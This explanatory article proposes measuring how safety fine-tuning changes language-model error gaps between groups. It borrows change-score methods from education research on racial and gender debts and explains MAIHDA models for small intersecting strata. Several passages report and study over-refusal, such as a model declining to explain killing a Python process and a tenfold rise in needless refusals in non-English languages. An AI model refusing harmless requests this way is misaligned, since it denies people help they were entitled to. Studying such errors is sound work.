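# Does safety fine-tuning narrow or widen performance gaps between groups? Intersectional baselines and change scores as an evaluation method

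## The question and the background it needs

Safety fine-tuning is further training that aims to reduce a language model's harmful outputs. It can help some groups of people more than others. Suppose a model errs on 10% of one group's requests and 20% of another's, and after safety fine-tuning the rates are 6% and 18%. Both error rates fall, but the first falls by 4 percentage points and the second by only 2, so the gap between the groups grows from 10 points to 12.

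The first group is the reference group, and the gap is the second group's score minus the reference group's. The scores before training are the baseline. The change in the gap is the gap after training minus the gap before, which here is plus 2 points. The change looks larger as a ratio, with the second group's rate going from twice the reference group's to three times. Education researchers use the same subtraction to find out whether a science course narrows the differences students start with. Applying this method to a language model requires specifying exactly which training corresponds to the course and which errors to the exam.

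### How developers make an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, developers repeatedly adjust the model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data for every stage, as well as checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by much shorter runs on selected material.

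Supervised fine-tuning teaches this text predictor to answer requests by training it on example requests paired with good responses. Preference tuning then uses pairs of responses to the same request, one better and one worse. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to score responses as people would, then train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, skips the scoring model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs. Olmo's developers finish with reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks where a rule or a test can check the result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer.

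Safety data usually enter during supervised fine-tuning, when developers mix ordinary requests with harmful ones whose model answer is a refusal. A little goes a long way. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals at about 5% of the examples were often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Developers can also set the balance directly. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimises as

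loss = α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless ones),

where α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more weight on safety and may cost some usefulness.

For the Instruct models of the Olmo 3 family, safety prompts make up about 110,000 of the 2.15 million prompts for supervised fine-tuning (5%) and about 27,000 of the 260,000 for preference tuning (10%). The reinforcement learning data have no safety category, but this last stage can still change safety scores. The family's 32-billion-parameter Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored 65.3 on the project's safety evaluation after preference tuning and 83.6 after a long run of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instruction following and chat.

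Safety fine-tuning is one part of alignment training, the process that turns a base model into an assistant. It is hard to separate from the rest because the same training file often contains both refusals and ordinary answers, such as recipes. If a tester subtracts the base model's score from the assistant's, the result measures the effect of alignment training as a whole.

A guardrail is a filter, separate from the model, that blocks inputs or outputs and makes its own mistakes. *HoloAegis* (2026) compared two guardrails, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, on XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless requests resemble harmful ones. WildGuard scored 0.98 and ShieldGemma 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Swapping one for the other would change which requests get through without changing the model, so a test of fine-tuning has to switch the guardrail off or hold it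 fixed.

### Three kinds of error

A model can give a wrong answer, refuse a harmless request (over-refusal), or produce a harmful output that its training should have prevented. The rates of these errors have different denominators, which are the number of questions with a known answer, harmless requests, and harmful requests, respectively. A wrong answer or a needless refusal harms the person who asked, whereas a harmful output may harm someone else, such as members of a group that the text insults.

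None of these rates can stand in for the others. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 finished assistants and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that look risky and a smaller set of toxic ones, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B showed the opposite pattern, at 0.3% and 29.7%. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. A model that refuses often is therefore not necessarily safe. Alarming words alone seem to trigger some refusals. For example, a Llama-2 model declined to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a running program.

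That is a comparison between models. For what happens inside one model there is a before-and-after experiment. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, took several open models and fine-tuned them on refusals, answers to harmless requests and general instruction data. They then tested each model on harmful requests in 60 languages and on harmless twins of those requests, with another language model as judge. These are the rates for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct:

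| | English, before | English, after | Mean of 60 languages, before | Mean of 60 languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 1.3% | 1.5% | 21.5% | 4.3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 10.3% | 10.3% | 2.7% | 28.4% |

Across the 60 languages, safety fine-tuning cut harmful answers by four fifths and increased needless refusals tenfold, though English speakers would have noticed almost no change. With English as the reference, the gap in harmful answers shrank from 20.2 points to 2.8. The gap in needless refusals went from −7.6 points, with English speakers worse off, to +18.1, with speakers of other languages worse off. Whether the training narrowed or widened the gap between languages therefore depends on which error one counts. A further round of preference tuning brought the mean rate of needless refusals down to 19.8%, still far above where it started.

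The over-refusal figure may be overstated. Safety experts fluent in the languages checked a sample of prompts and accepted 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of those refusals may have been reasonable. In a check on two other models, most of the added over-refusals were partial or hedged answers, and they largely disappeared when Neuwinger and colleagues counted only outright refusals. A second judge found a change in the same direction in that check.

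The same Olmo model also gave more wrong answers, with its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, falling from 67.1% to 60.6%. This drop can't be attributed entirely to refusals, since general instruction data made up nearly three quarters of the training mix. Ettinger and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect, because they added safety examples to a small fixed mix and compared the results. Their benchmark average rose from 39.2 to 40.9 in one series but fell from 29.0 to 27.0 in the other, where the score on a coding test dropped from 23.2 to 14.0. These results don't support a general rule about whether accuracy will rise or fall.

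### Groups that intersect

Languages are fairly easy groups to define, but most of the groups that matter in education and in discrimination law are combinations of attributes. The reason for studying these combinations goes back to a legal argument in Crenshaw's *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), which examined a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors over its seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a seniority-based layoff. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It dismissed the race claim, advising the plaintiffs to join another lawsuit against the company, and refused to hear a claim that combined race and sex. Crenshaw argued that under such a rule, the law protects Black women only as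 far as their experience coincides with that of white women or of Black men.

Intersectionality is the name for this idea, that disadvantages can combine into something that neither attribute reveals by itself. The same blind spot appears in error rates. Here are invented results for a model that answered 1,900 requests:

| Errors | Women | Men | Women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 of 100 (30%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
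| White | 20 of 400 (5%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 140 of 1,400 (10%) |
| Black and white | 50 of 500 (10%) | 140 of 1,400 (10%) | 190 of 1,900 (10%) |

An auditor finds a 10% error rate for both Black and white users, and the same rate for both women and men. But Black women get an error on nearly one request in three.

The rate for women is the average of the rates for Black and white women, weighted by their numbers: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama (2023) prove the general point in *Intersectional Fairness*. A larger group's rate always lies between the lowest and highest rates among its parts, so equal rates in all the smallest groups guarantee equal rates by race and by sex, but not the reverse. The same is true of changes in rates, provided the groups keep the same proportions in both tests, so results for women can improve on average while results for Black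 women get worse.

Real systems have shown a milder form of the pattern. In the best-known example, summarised by Filippi and colleagues, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial face-analysis systems in 2018. All three did better on men and on people with lighter skin, and accuracy dropped drastically for darker-skinned women.

Each such combination of attributes is a stratum, and the number of strata grows quickly. Four attributes with two values each make 16 strata and ten make 1,024, and many of these will contain hardly anyone. The same problem arose in another of Crenshaw's cases, in which a Black woman sued Hughes Helicopters. The court let her use only statistics on Black women, and the company employed too few of them for any disparity to be statistically significant.

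### Why a baseline is needed

Testing a finished assistant can show that a gap exists. Al Hasan and Biswas sorted prompts by the group they mention and found several gaps. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts in the same benchmark. Airavata gave harmful answers to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability, compared with 4.2% across all groups. The researchers attribute the gaps to safety datasets that concentrate on publicly prominent groups and neglect disability. This may well be right, but they acknowledge that they "cannot directly verify this from model behavior alone".

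Someone who tests only the finished model sees the final rates of 6% and 18%, but can't tell from them how training changed the gap. If the model started at 10% and 20%, training widened the gap by 2 points. If it started at 10% and 30%, training narrowed the gap by 8 points, and if it started at 14% and 26%, training left the gap unchanged.

Testing checkpoints can partly settle such questions. Neuwinger and colleagues ran OR-Bench's harmless-looking prompts on the developers' own checkpoints of two models. The finished Olmo 3 Instruct refused 52.5% of them, and the finished Apertus-8B, a Swiss model, refused 82.6%. The researchers estimate that about a fifth of those prompts do deserve a refusal. Both base models refused 3% or less, but base models barely follow instructions, so their low rates are weak evidence of good judgment. In Apertus, the jump came with supervised fine-tuning, which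 took the rate to 81.7%. Olmo refused only 10.1% after that stage, so most of its increase came from preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Testing only the finished models would not have revealed this difference.

Pretraining can also affect how a model behaves after safety training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers took two copies of a partly trained model and finished pretraining one on ordinary web pages and the other on safety-related material. They then gave both copies identical fine-tuning and preference tuning, but the copies ended up refusing harmful requests at different rates. A performance gap between groups could likewise originate in pretraining, and only a measurement taken before safety training would reveal that.

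That measurement is not always possible. Qwen 3 32B has no public base model. Developers also tend not to release their alignment data, so *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) relies for its main analysis on base models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. Even when everything is public, the right "before" model can take work to identify. Olmo 3 Instruct starts from a Think checkpoint whose training already included about 90,000 safety prompts, so the checkpoint immediately before its own fine-tuning does not show how a model without safety training performs.

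A baseline can also lead people to treat the starting gap as natural. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, argue that differences between groups in recorded merit or risk often result from unfair social processes, and that a fair system should correct them. They offer one measure of disparity in a system's outcomes and another of the bias the algorithm itself adds, and they describe the second as slightly more conservative politically. The change in a gap is the second kind of measure. If training lowers a model's error rates for two groups from 14% and 26% to 6% and 18%, the gap stays at 12 percentage points, but the second group's error rate is then three times the first's.

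## Educational debts before and after science courses

In 2006, the American education scholar Gloria Ladson-Billings proposed calling the achievement gap an education debt, so that people would stop treating a starting gap as natural. The debt is the schooling that society could and should have paid for, mainly for poor children, but didn't. *A Nation in Debt* (Rebora, 2008) quotes her explanation that the word "debt" makes every member of a democratic society partly responsible, whereas "gap" leaves the problem to students, their families and their schools.

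### The same subtraction with another meaning

A circle of researchers around Ben Van Dusen and Jayson Nissen turned this idea into a measurement:

debt = reference group's score − other group's score

An educational debt is the gap from the previous section with its sign reversed. Higher test scores are better, so subtracting a group's score from the reference group's makes a positive number mean a disadvantage, as it did for error rates. If the reference group scores 50% and another group scores 38%, the difference is 12 points, whether it is called a gap or a debt.

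Ladson-Billings's debt consists of schooling that children never received, and a difference in test scores is only one likely consequence of that. Nissen, Her Many Horses and Van Dusen (2021) accept this in *Investigating society's educational debts due to racism and sexism in student attitudes*, where they write that no single measure can show that a course or a college has repaid all it owes.

Calling the 12-point difference a debt changes how people interpret it. Someone who thinks of it as an achievement gap will probably look for the explanation in the students' preparation or effort, while someone who thinks of it as a debt will look at school funding, access to advanced classes, and the college course itself. The word also changes the standard for success. Van Dusen and Nissen use one of two rival definitions of equity, equal average scores at the end of the course, so a course that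 teaches everyone equally well still leaves the debt in place.

A course can repay a debt (at least in part), preserve it or widen it. The researchers' own verbs are mitigate, perpetuate and exacerbate. Because the debt is a difference between two scores, its change is a difference between two gains:

change in debt = reference group's gain − other group's gain

If the reference group goes from 50% to 70% and the other group from 38% to 55%, the debt grows from 12 points to 15, even though both groups learned a great deal. For a debt that stays the same, Sbeglia and Nehm (2024), in *Building conceptual and methodological bridges between SSE's diversity, equity, and inclusion statement*, prefer the word "maintain" to "perpetuate" because equal gains for everyone can take a teacher a lot of work, and a reproachful word may put people off using the framework.

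### Does the word assume a cause?

Calling a difference in test scores a "debt" implies that society caused it, which the scores alone can't establish. The researchers are open about the source of this claim. *A QuantCrit Investigation of Society's Educational Debts Due to Racism and Sexism* (Van Dusen, Nissen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of chemistry students, lists the central role of oppression among its principles and names racism and sexism as the causes of the differences in its model's results. QuantCrit, short for quantitative critical race theory, combines statistics with the premise that racism is a normal part of how institutions work. The researchers therefore assumed the cause, and their analysis could not test it.

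Sbeglia and Nehm use the debt framework, but they object that some differences may come from interest or exposure, because a topic can matter more in one group's culture than in another's. They don't think this explains differences in knowledge of evolution. American schools are supposed to teach evolution to everyone, so Sbeglia and Nehm take unequal knowledge of it as a sign of unequal schooling.

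QuantCrit researchers reply that no presentation of data is neutral. *Society's educational debts in biology, chemistry, and physics* (Van Dusen, Nissen and Johnson, 2024) argues that if researchers publish a difference without naming a cause, readers will fall back on the usual explanation, that something is wrong with the students. The guide *How to "QuantCrit"* makes "numbers are not neutral" one of its five principles, and mentions "ferocious criticism" from people who regard numbers as objective. The survey used in the study of attitudes is a good example of the principle. It scores students on how closely their views about learning physics match those of experts, so every score depends on which experts were chosen. The survey's developers interviewed three physicists and checked the scoring with sixteen, but did not report who they were. Nissen and colleagues also apply the principle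 to their own work, describing their data and methods as imperfect.

It would be hard to deny that people read numbers through their assumptions, but the missing evidence about cause has to come from other research. Van Dusen and colleagues, for example, cite studies which found that Black and Hispanic pupils had less access to good science and mathematics teaching before college.

That research helps explain the debt students bring to a course, but it explains much less about why the debt grows or shrinks during the term. A department can still decide to close a difference without knowing what caused it.

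### Nineteen groups in three sciences

Van Dusen and colleagues analysed the scores of 18,791 students in 305 introductory courses at 45 institutions. Students took the same test of basic concepts in their subject before and after the course, through an online platform called LASSO (Learning About STEM Student Outcomes). The researchers formed 20 groups by crossing five racial and ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Hispanic, White and White Hispanic) with gender and first-generation status. First-generation students are those whose parents or guardians have no bachelor's degree. The reference group is continuing-generation White men, who have a parent or guardian with a degree, so each subject has 19 debts, one for each other group.

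| | Physics | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average debt before (points) | 12.3 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| Average debt after (points) | 11.7 | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| Change (points) | −0.6 | +2.5 | −4.1 |
| Average gain from the course (points) | 19.6 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Debt before, as a share of the gain | 63% | 36% | 104% |
| Debt after, as a share of the gain | 60% | 53% | 56% |

On average, then, physics courses preserved the debts, biology courses widened them and chemistry courses repaid nearly half.

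The physics average combines debts that grew with debts that shrank. First-generation Black men gained 13.6 points while the reference group gained 18.8, so their debt grew from 12.4 points to 17.6. The debts of both groups of White women shrank by more than 4 points. In biology, sixteen debts grew, and the three that shrank were those of first-generation Hispanic, White and White Hispanic men. In chemistry, no debt grew, but the debt of first-generation Black men stayed at 11.2 points and went from seventh largest before the course to largest after it because the others shrank.

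First-generation status mattered very little for White men, who were never more than 2.5 points behind the reference group. But among Black men in physics, first-generation students finished 7.2 points behind those with a graduate parent. An analysis by race alone or by first-generation status alone would have obscured this difference.

These averages give each of the nineteen groups equal weight, however few students it contains. Weighting the physics groups by the number of students who took the first test gives an average debt of about 10.1 points before the course and 8.8 after. That fall is twice as large as with equal weights, mostly because White women are numerous and their debts shrank.

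### How the model predicts a group's score

These scores are predictions from a regression with interaction terms. (MAIHDA, a different regression for intersecting groups, comes later.) An interaction term lets the score for a combination of attributes differ from what the separate attributes would add up to. For first-generation Black men after the physics course, the sum is

51.0 = 47.7 + 18.1 − 3.3 − 5.9 − 1.0 − 4.6.

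The regression happens to start from continuing-generation Asian men, who scored 47.7 before the course and gained 18.1. The model then subtracts 3.3 points for first-generation students, 5.9 for Black students, and another 1.0 because these two groups' gains differ slightly from the starting group's. The final 4.6 points are the interaction, which applies only to students who are both Black and first-generation.

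Most of that interaction, 3.5 points, concerns the gain during the course, and its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is about 3.6. So roughly two thirds of the 5.2-point widening for first-generation Black men comes from a term whose true value could easily be zero. The same term is also negative in biology and chemistry, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But this agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the researchers used the physics results as the starting assumptions for the other two models. They report that their conclusions would be the same without such assumptions.

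### Dividing the debt by the learning

Points on physics and chemistry tests are not equivalent, so Van Dusen and colleagues compared subjects by dividing each average debt by the average gain. This expresses the debt as a share of what students learned on average in a term.

Dividing the debts by the learning gain changes the order of the subjects. Before the courses, physics had the largest debt in points, but chemistry had the largest relative to learning, at slightly more than a term's worth. After the courses, the physics debt was still more than twice the chemistry debt in points, but the debts were almost equal as shares of the gain, between 53% and 60%. The division can't change whether a subject's debt grew or shrank, because it divides the debts before and after the course by the same gain.

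Dividing by the average gain makes a debt look bigger where students learn less. Chemistry's remaining debt of 4.9 points comes to 56% only because the average gain was 8.6 points. Dividing instead by the standard deviation, which measures how widely students' scores vary, gives final debts of 0.54 in physics, 0.45 in biology and 0.25 in chemistry, and the subjects no longer look alike.

In the earlier chemistry study, the largest debts, expressed the same way, were up to two and a half times what the course teaches. Women and Black men finished that course with lower average scores than White men had at the start. Students may not learn as much on a second attempt, so taking the course two and a half times might not repay the debt.

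Sbeglia and Nehm raise a related problem: the verdicts ignore how much students learned. In the three-subject study's chemistry data, the reference group, continuing-generation White men, gained only 5.9 points and the other groups gained about 10 on average, so the debts shrank partly because the reference group learned so little. Sbeglia and Nehm would report the size of the gains next to every verdict. In the biology course they studied, which had more than 3,500 students over 11 semesters, students learned a lot about evolution and the debts mostly stayed the same. They count that as progress, though incomplete. However, they treated groups as learning equally when the difference in gains was not statistically significant, and a real difference can miss significance when a group is small. Van Dusen and Nissen avoid significance tests for this reason.

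### Missing data, selection and the lack of lectures

The chemistry result is the most encouraging of the three but has the weakest data. First-generation status was missing for 88% of the chemistry records, compared with 62% in physics and 61% in biology, mainly because LASSO added the question partway through data collection. The researchers used multiple imputation, which generates several plausible versions of the missing values and combines the results. Nearly half of the final chemistry scores were also missing. Race and gender data were almost complete, so the finding that debts to Hispanic women shrank is better supported than any breakdown of that result by their parents' education.

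Imputation can't fully make up for missing scores from students who skip a test. Nissen and colleagues note that students with high grades are the most likely to take these tests, and that their data didn't include final grades, which would have helped correct for this.

The measured debts also depend on who takes the course. White men's share of physics students was 2.1 times their share of the US population aged 18 to 24, while the ratio was 0.4 for Black women and 0.5 for Black men. If unequal schooling keeps many Black students out of college physics, those who get in are probably better prepared than those who don't, so the measured debts are too small. Van Dusen and colleagues expect this bias to be stronger in physics and chemistry than in biology. The bias should affect the size of the debts more than how much they change during the course, since the students who take the second test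 are largely those who took the first.

The most serious limit for judging a teaching method is that 300 of the 305 courses used collaborative learning, in which students work through problems together, so there were almost no lecture-only courses for comparison. The study shows that collaborative teaching doesn't reliably repay debts, but not whether lectures would have done better or worse. Van Dusen and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Theobald and others in which active teaching narrowed differences compared with lectures. Both findings can be true. If lectures would have widened the biology debt by 4 points, a collaborative course that widened it by 2.5 was an improvement. Comparing a language model only before and after safety fine-tuning has the same limit, though a developer can at least train a second copy without the safety examples.

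### Three verdicts on one set of courses

Nissen and Van Dusen (2021), in *Societal Educational Debts Due to Racism and Sexism*, studied 3,686 students in 83 courses on electricity and magnetism, usually the second physics course for future scientists and engineers. They had no data on first-generation status, so there are ten groups, with all White men as the reference. White men went from 34.1% to 53.6%. The other groups' debts, in points, follow from the predicted scores:

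| Group | Debt before | Debt after | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 4.9 | 8.5 | +3.6 | widened |
| Black women | 8.3 | 10.3 | +2.0 | widened |
| Hispanic women | 11.4 | 11.9 | +0.5 | preserved |
| Hispanic men | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0.0 | preserved |
| White Hispanic men | 2.1 | 1.7 | −0.4 | preserved |
| White women | 5.6 | 5.0 | −0.6 | preserved |
| White Hispanic women | 5.6 | 4.6 | −1.0 | preserved |
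| Asian men | 0.8 | −1.2 | −2.0 | repaid |
| Asian women | 5.5 | 2.1 | −3.4 | repaid |

The average of the nine debts barely changes, from 5.6 points before the courses to 5.4 after. A reader who saw only that average would conclude that the courses preserved the debts, and would miss the changes for Black and Asian students.

Some of these verdicts are less secure than others. The 2.0-point increase for Black women is smaller than the standard error of their final score (2.7). The verdict for Asian women depends on which group they are compared with. They started level with White women and finished 2.9 points ahead, but they were still 2.1 points behind White men.

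The first test was also too hard to separate students well. Scores bunched near the bottom (a floor effect), which probably made the starting debts look smaller than they were. Some of the apparent widening may therefore be debt that existed from the start. Nissen and Van Dusen tried to address this by looking at each group's gain as well as its debts, but gains can't solve the problem because they depend on the same first test, and the difference between two groups' gains equals the change in the debt.

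When a course repays an educational debt, it does so only on the test used to measure it. Nissen and Van Dusen point out that Asian students, who did well here, still face large debts in attitudes towards physics. They also note that the category "Asian" combines ethnic groups with very different opportunities, so high scores in the larger groups can hide low scores in the smaller ones.

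## Estimating many small intersecting groups

Splitting a broad category such as "Asian" can show differences that don't appear in its average, but it leaves fewer people in each group. *Conducting Intersectional Quantitative Analysis with MAIHDA for Education Research* (Van Dusen, Nissen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 9,672 physics students on the LASSO platform ticked or wrote in 546 different combinations of race and gender, only 53 of which had ten or more students.

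Researchers often merge small groups, which can hide a real difference. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (Le, Angell and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of university physics grades by Shafer and others. Shafer's team found no evidence of racial inequity when they compared "underrepresented minorities" with everyone else, but when they separated the groups, they found that Black and Asian American students had lower grades than White students.

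Multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA) lets researchers keep the small groups in the analysis. It combines each group's own scores with a prediction based on all the other groups.

### Too few people and too many terms

The simplest alternative is to average each group's scores separately. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of people. If scores within a group have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 1.8 points for an average of 120 people and 5.8 points for an average of 12. If 12 people take one test and a different 12 take the next, the standard error of the change in their average is 8.2 points. The largest changes in debt in the earlier physics results were about 5 points, so groups of 12 would be too small to detect them reliably.

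Small samples also make groups look more unequal than they are, because

variance of observed averages = variance of true averages + (variance within groups ÷ number of people per group).

Suppose the true averages have a variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5 points. With 12 people per group, chance adds 400/12, or about 33, so the observed averages have a variance of about 58 and a standard deviation of 7.6 points. More than half of that variance is chance, so the groups at the top and bottom of a ranking will often be there by luck.

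A regression with interaction terms, the method used in the three-subject study, doesn't solve this. To predict both test scores of Hispanic men who are also American Indian or Alaska Native, the regression needs a term for each of the three attributes and one for the second test. It also needs six terms for pairs of these, four for triples and one for all four together. Covering all 53 groups with ten or more students took 196 coefficients. Leckie, Bell and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Statistical Advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy* that a regression with every possible interaction reproduces the separate averages, so it has the same chance errors.

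Dropping interactions that are not statistically significant makes the regression manageable, but this is most likely to remove the terms for the smallest groups, even when the true differences are large.

### Groups as clusters

The sociologist Clare Evans and her colleagues developed MAIHDA for research on health inequalities. Education researchers have long used multilevel models to group pupils by school, and MAIHDA groups people by stratum in the same way. "Individual heterogeneity" means the differences among people in the same stratum, and "discriminatory accuracy" means how well a person's stratum predicts whether their score is high or low.

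Researchers fit two models. The first, the null model, leaves out the attributes and records only which stratum each person belongs to:

y_ij = β₀ + u_j + e_ij

Here y_ij is the score of person i in stratum j, and β₀ is the overall mean. The stratum effect u_j is the difference between the stratum's true average and that mean, and e_ij is the difference between the person's score and the stratum's average. The model assumes that both kinds of difference follow a bell curve, with variance σ²_u between strata and σ²_e within them. The share of the variance that lies between strata is the variance partition coefficient (VPC):

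VPC = σ²_u / (σ²_u + σ²_e)

Leckie and colleagues illustrate this with results from Keller and others for 5,451 German fifteen-year-olds who took an international reading test. Gender, immigrant background, parents' education and five levels of parents' occupation make 40 strata. The variance is 1,698 between strata and 9,012 within them, so the VPC is 15.9% and the other 84% of the variation is among pupils in the same stratum. Most applications of MAIHDA find a VPC between 1% and 20%. Prior, Evans and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sociodemographic inequalities in student achievement* that when the VPC is low, a programme aimed at the lowest-scoring strata will miss many struggling pupils in other strata.

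The second model, the additive model, includes the attributes but no interactions between them:

y_ij = β₀ + β₁x₁_j + … + β_p x_pj + u_j + e_ij

Each x is 1 if the stratum has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The terms before u_j make up the additive prediction, the score expected if the effects of the attributes add up. The stratum effect is now the difference between the stratum's true average and its additive prediction, so it combines all the interactions. The model describes the stratum effects with a single variance, whereas the regression needed a separate coefficient for each interaction.

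The proportional change in variance (PCV) gives the share of the differences between strata that the main effects explain:

PCV = (σ²_u in the null model − σ²_u in the additive model) / σ²_u in the null model

In the German data, the variance between strata drops from 1,698 to 144, a PCV of about 91%. Values from 60% to 95% are typical. Prior and colleagues also found mainly additive differences among 144 strata of London pupils, both in 90,744 children aged 11 and in 71,321 aged 16. Gaps can be large even when the PCV is high. German boys scored about 26 points lower than girls, and pupils from immigrant families about 43 points lower than other pupils, so the two disadvantages add up to about 69 points.

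### Shrinking an estimate towards its prediction

MAIHDA estimates a stratum's average as a compromise between the scores that researchers observed and the additive prediction:

estimate = additive prediction + w × (observed average − additive prediction)

w = σ²_u / (σ²_u + σ²_e / n)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and grows with n, the number of people in the stratum, so the pull towards the prediction, called shrinkage, is strongest in the smallest strata. The table shows its effect on four groups of German pupils whose parents have high-status occupations but no university entrance certificate.

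| Pupils | Number | Observed average | Additive prediction | Weight on observed average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, non-immigrant | 8 | 536 | 531 | 0.11 | 532 |
| Boys, non-immigrant | 14 | 463 | 505 | 0.18 | 497 |
| Girls, immigrant | 3 | 412 | 489 | 0.05 | 485 |
| Boys, immigrant | 3 | 362 | 463 | 0.05 | 458 |

The estimate for the three immigrant boys is 96 points above their observed average, which has a standard error of about 55 points. Their own scores have a weight of only 5%, so the estimate is based mostly on general patterns for boys, immigrant families, and parents' education and jobs.

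The null model can also estimate stratum means by shrinking each one towards the overall mean. For the fourteen non-immigrant boys, it gives 468, which is 29 points lower than the additive model's estimate. Leckie and colleagues recommend the additive model because its predictions are usually closer to the truth than a single mean for everyone.

### Separate strata for the two tests

In the 2025 guide, Van Dusen and colleagues gave each group one stratum for the test before the course (the pretest) and another for the test after it (the posttest). The 546 groups therefore make 1,092 strata. If δ is the posttest coefficient in the additive part of the model, the predicted gain is

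gain of group j = δ + u_j(post) − u_j(pre).

If each group had only one stratum, the same stratum effect would apply to both tests and cancel out, so every group would have a gain of δ. Every educational debt would then stay the same by assumption, and the model could not show whether teaching reduced or increased it.

For the guide, Van Dusen and colleagues compared MAIHDA with a regression containing all the necessary interactions. They used data from students in 310 courses at 40 institutions who took the Force Concept Inventory, a common test of Newtonian mechanics. MAIHDA needed 27 coefficients and took 2 hours to run, while the regression needed 196 coefficients and took 48 hours.

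The researchers then predicted both scores for the 53 groups with ten or more students. MAIHDA had the smaller standard error for 95 of the 106 predictions. On average the standard error fell from 4.9 points to 3.8, and in groups of 10 to 19 students it fell from 6.3 to 4.4. A common rule for interaction regressions is to report only groups of at least 20, which would have left 35 groups. Lowering the minimum to ten kept smaller groups, including three of American Indian or Alaska Native men with 11, 13 and 18 students.

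### Why a smaller standard error is not enough

A rule that assigned every group a score of 50 would have a standard error of zero, and would be wrong about nearly all of them. The standard error covers only chance and leaves out bias, a consistent error in one direction. Accuracy depends on both:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

Shrinkage reduces the variance and adds bias, so a fair test requires groups whose true scores are known. Van Dusen, Cian and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes*, created such groups by simulation. They took the average pretest scores of 20 groups of real physics students, declared these to be the true scores, and generated about 3,000 artificial datasets with random variation between students and between courses. They then measured how far each method's estimates were from the truth, in points:

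| Students in the dataset | All groups: interaction regression | All groups: MAIHDA | First-generation Black women: interaction regression | First-generation Black women: MAIHDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| 5,000 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

MAIHDA had the smaller average error in 56 of 60 comparisons (20 groups at three sample sizes). The error fell most for first-generation Black women, the smallest group. With about four of them in a dataset of 500 students, MAIHDA nearly halved the error.

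This supports the guide's claim that MAIHDA's smaller standard errors reflect better estimates. But its estimates for groups of fewer than ten people were slightly too low on average, mainly because of these women. Their true score was higher than the sum of the separate effects of being first-generation, Black and female, and shrinkage pulled the estimate down towards that sum.

One of the four exceptions concerned first-generation White Hispanic women. Even in datasets of 5,000 students, which included about 64 of these women, MAIHDA's average error was 2.7 points, compared with 2.3 for the regression. Shrinkage can therefore make estimates less accurate for groups that are no longer tiny.

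The simulation also had only one test, so it shows that MAIHDA estimates scores well but not whether it estimates changes well. Van Dusen and colleagues left for future research how to model an intervention whose effect differs between strata.

### False changes and hidden ones

Because the weight depends on the number of people, a change in that number can look like a change in performance. Suppose a stratum's true average is 10 points below its additive prediction, both before and after a course. Let the variance be 25 between strata and 400 within them. Then, on average over many samples,

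with 12 people: w = 25 / (25 + 400/12) = 0.43, so the estimated deviation is 4.3 points;

with 120 people: w = 25 / (25 + 400/120) = 0.88, so the estimated deviation is 8.8 points.

If 120 students take the first test and 12 take the second, the stratum will appear to have caught up by 4.5 points although its true position has not changed. If the numbers are reversed, it will appear to have fallen behind by 4.5 points.

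Samples are rarely this unequal, so the false change is usually smaller. In the guide's data, 84% of students took the pretest and 61% took the posttest. For a group of 100 students with the same variances and the same true deviation, these rates would create a false change of about half a point. One of Le and colleagues' subgroups had 18 students before and 10 after, which would create a false change of 1.4 points under the same assumptions. Fewer students usually take the second test, so groups that score below their additive prediction will tend to look as if they are catching up.

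Equal samples remove this error. A researcher can get them by keeping only students who took both tests, but in the guide's data that was 45% of students, and they may differ from the rest. Multiple imputation keeps everyone, though some scores then come from the imputation model.

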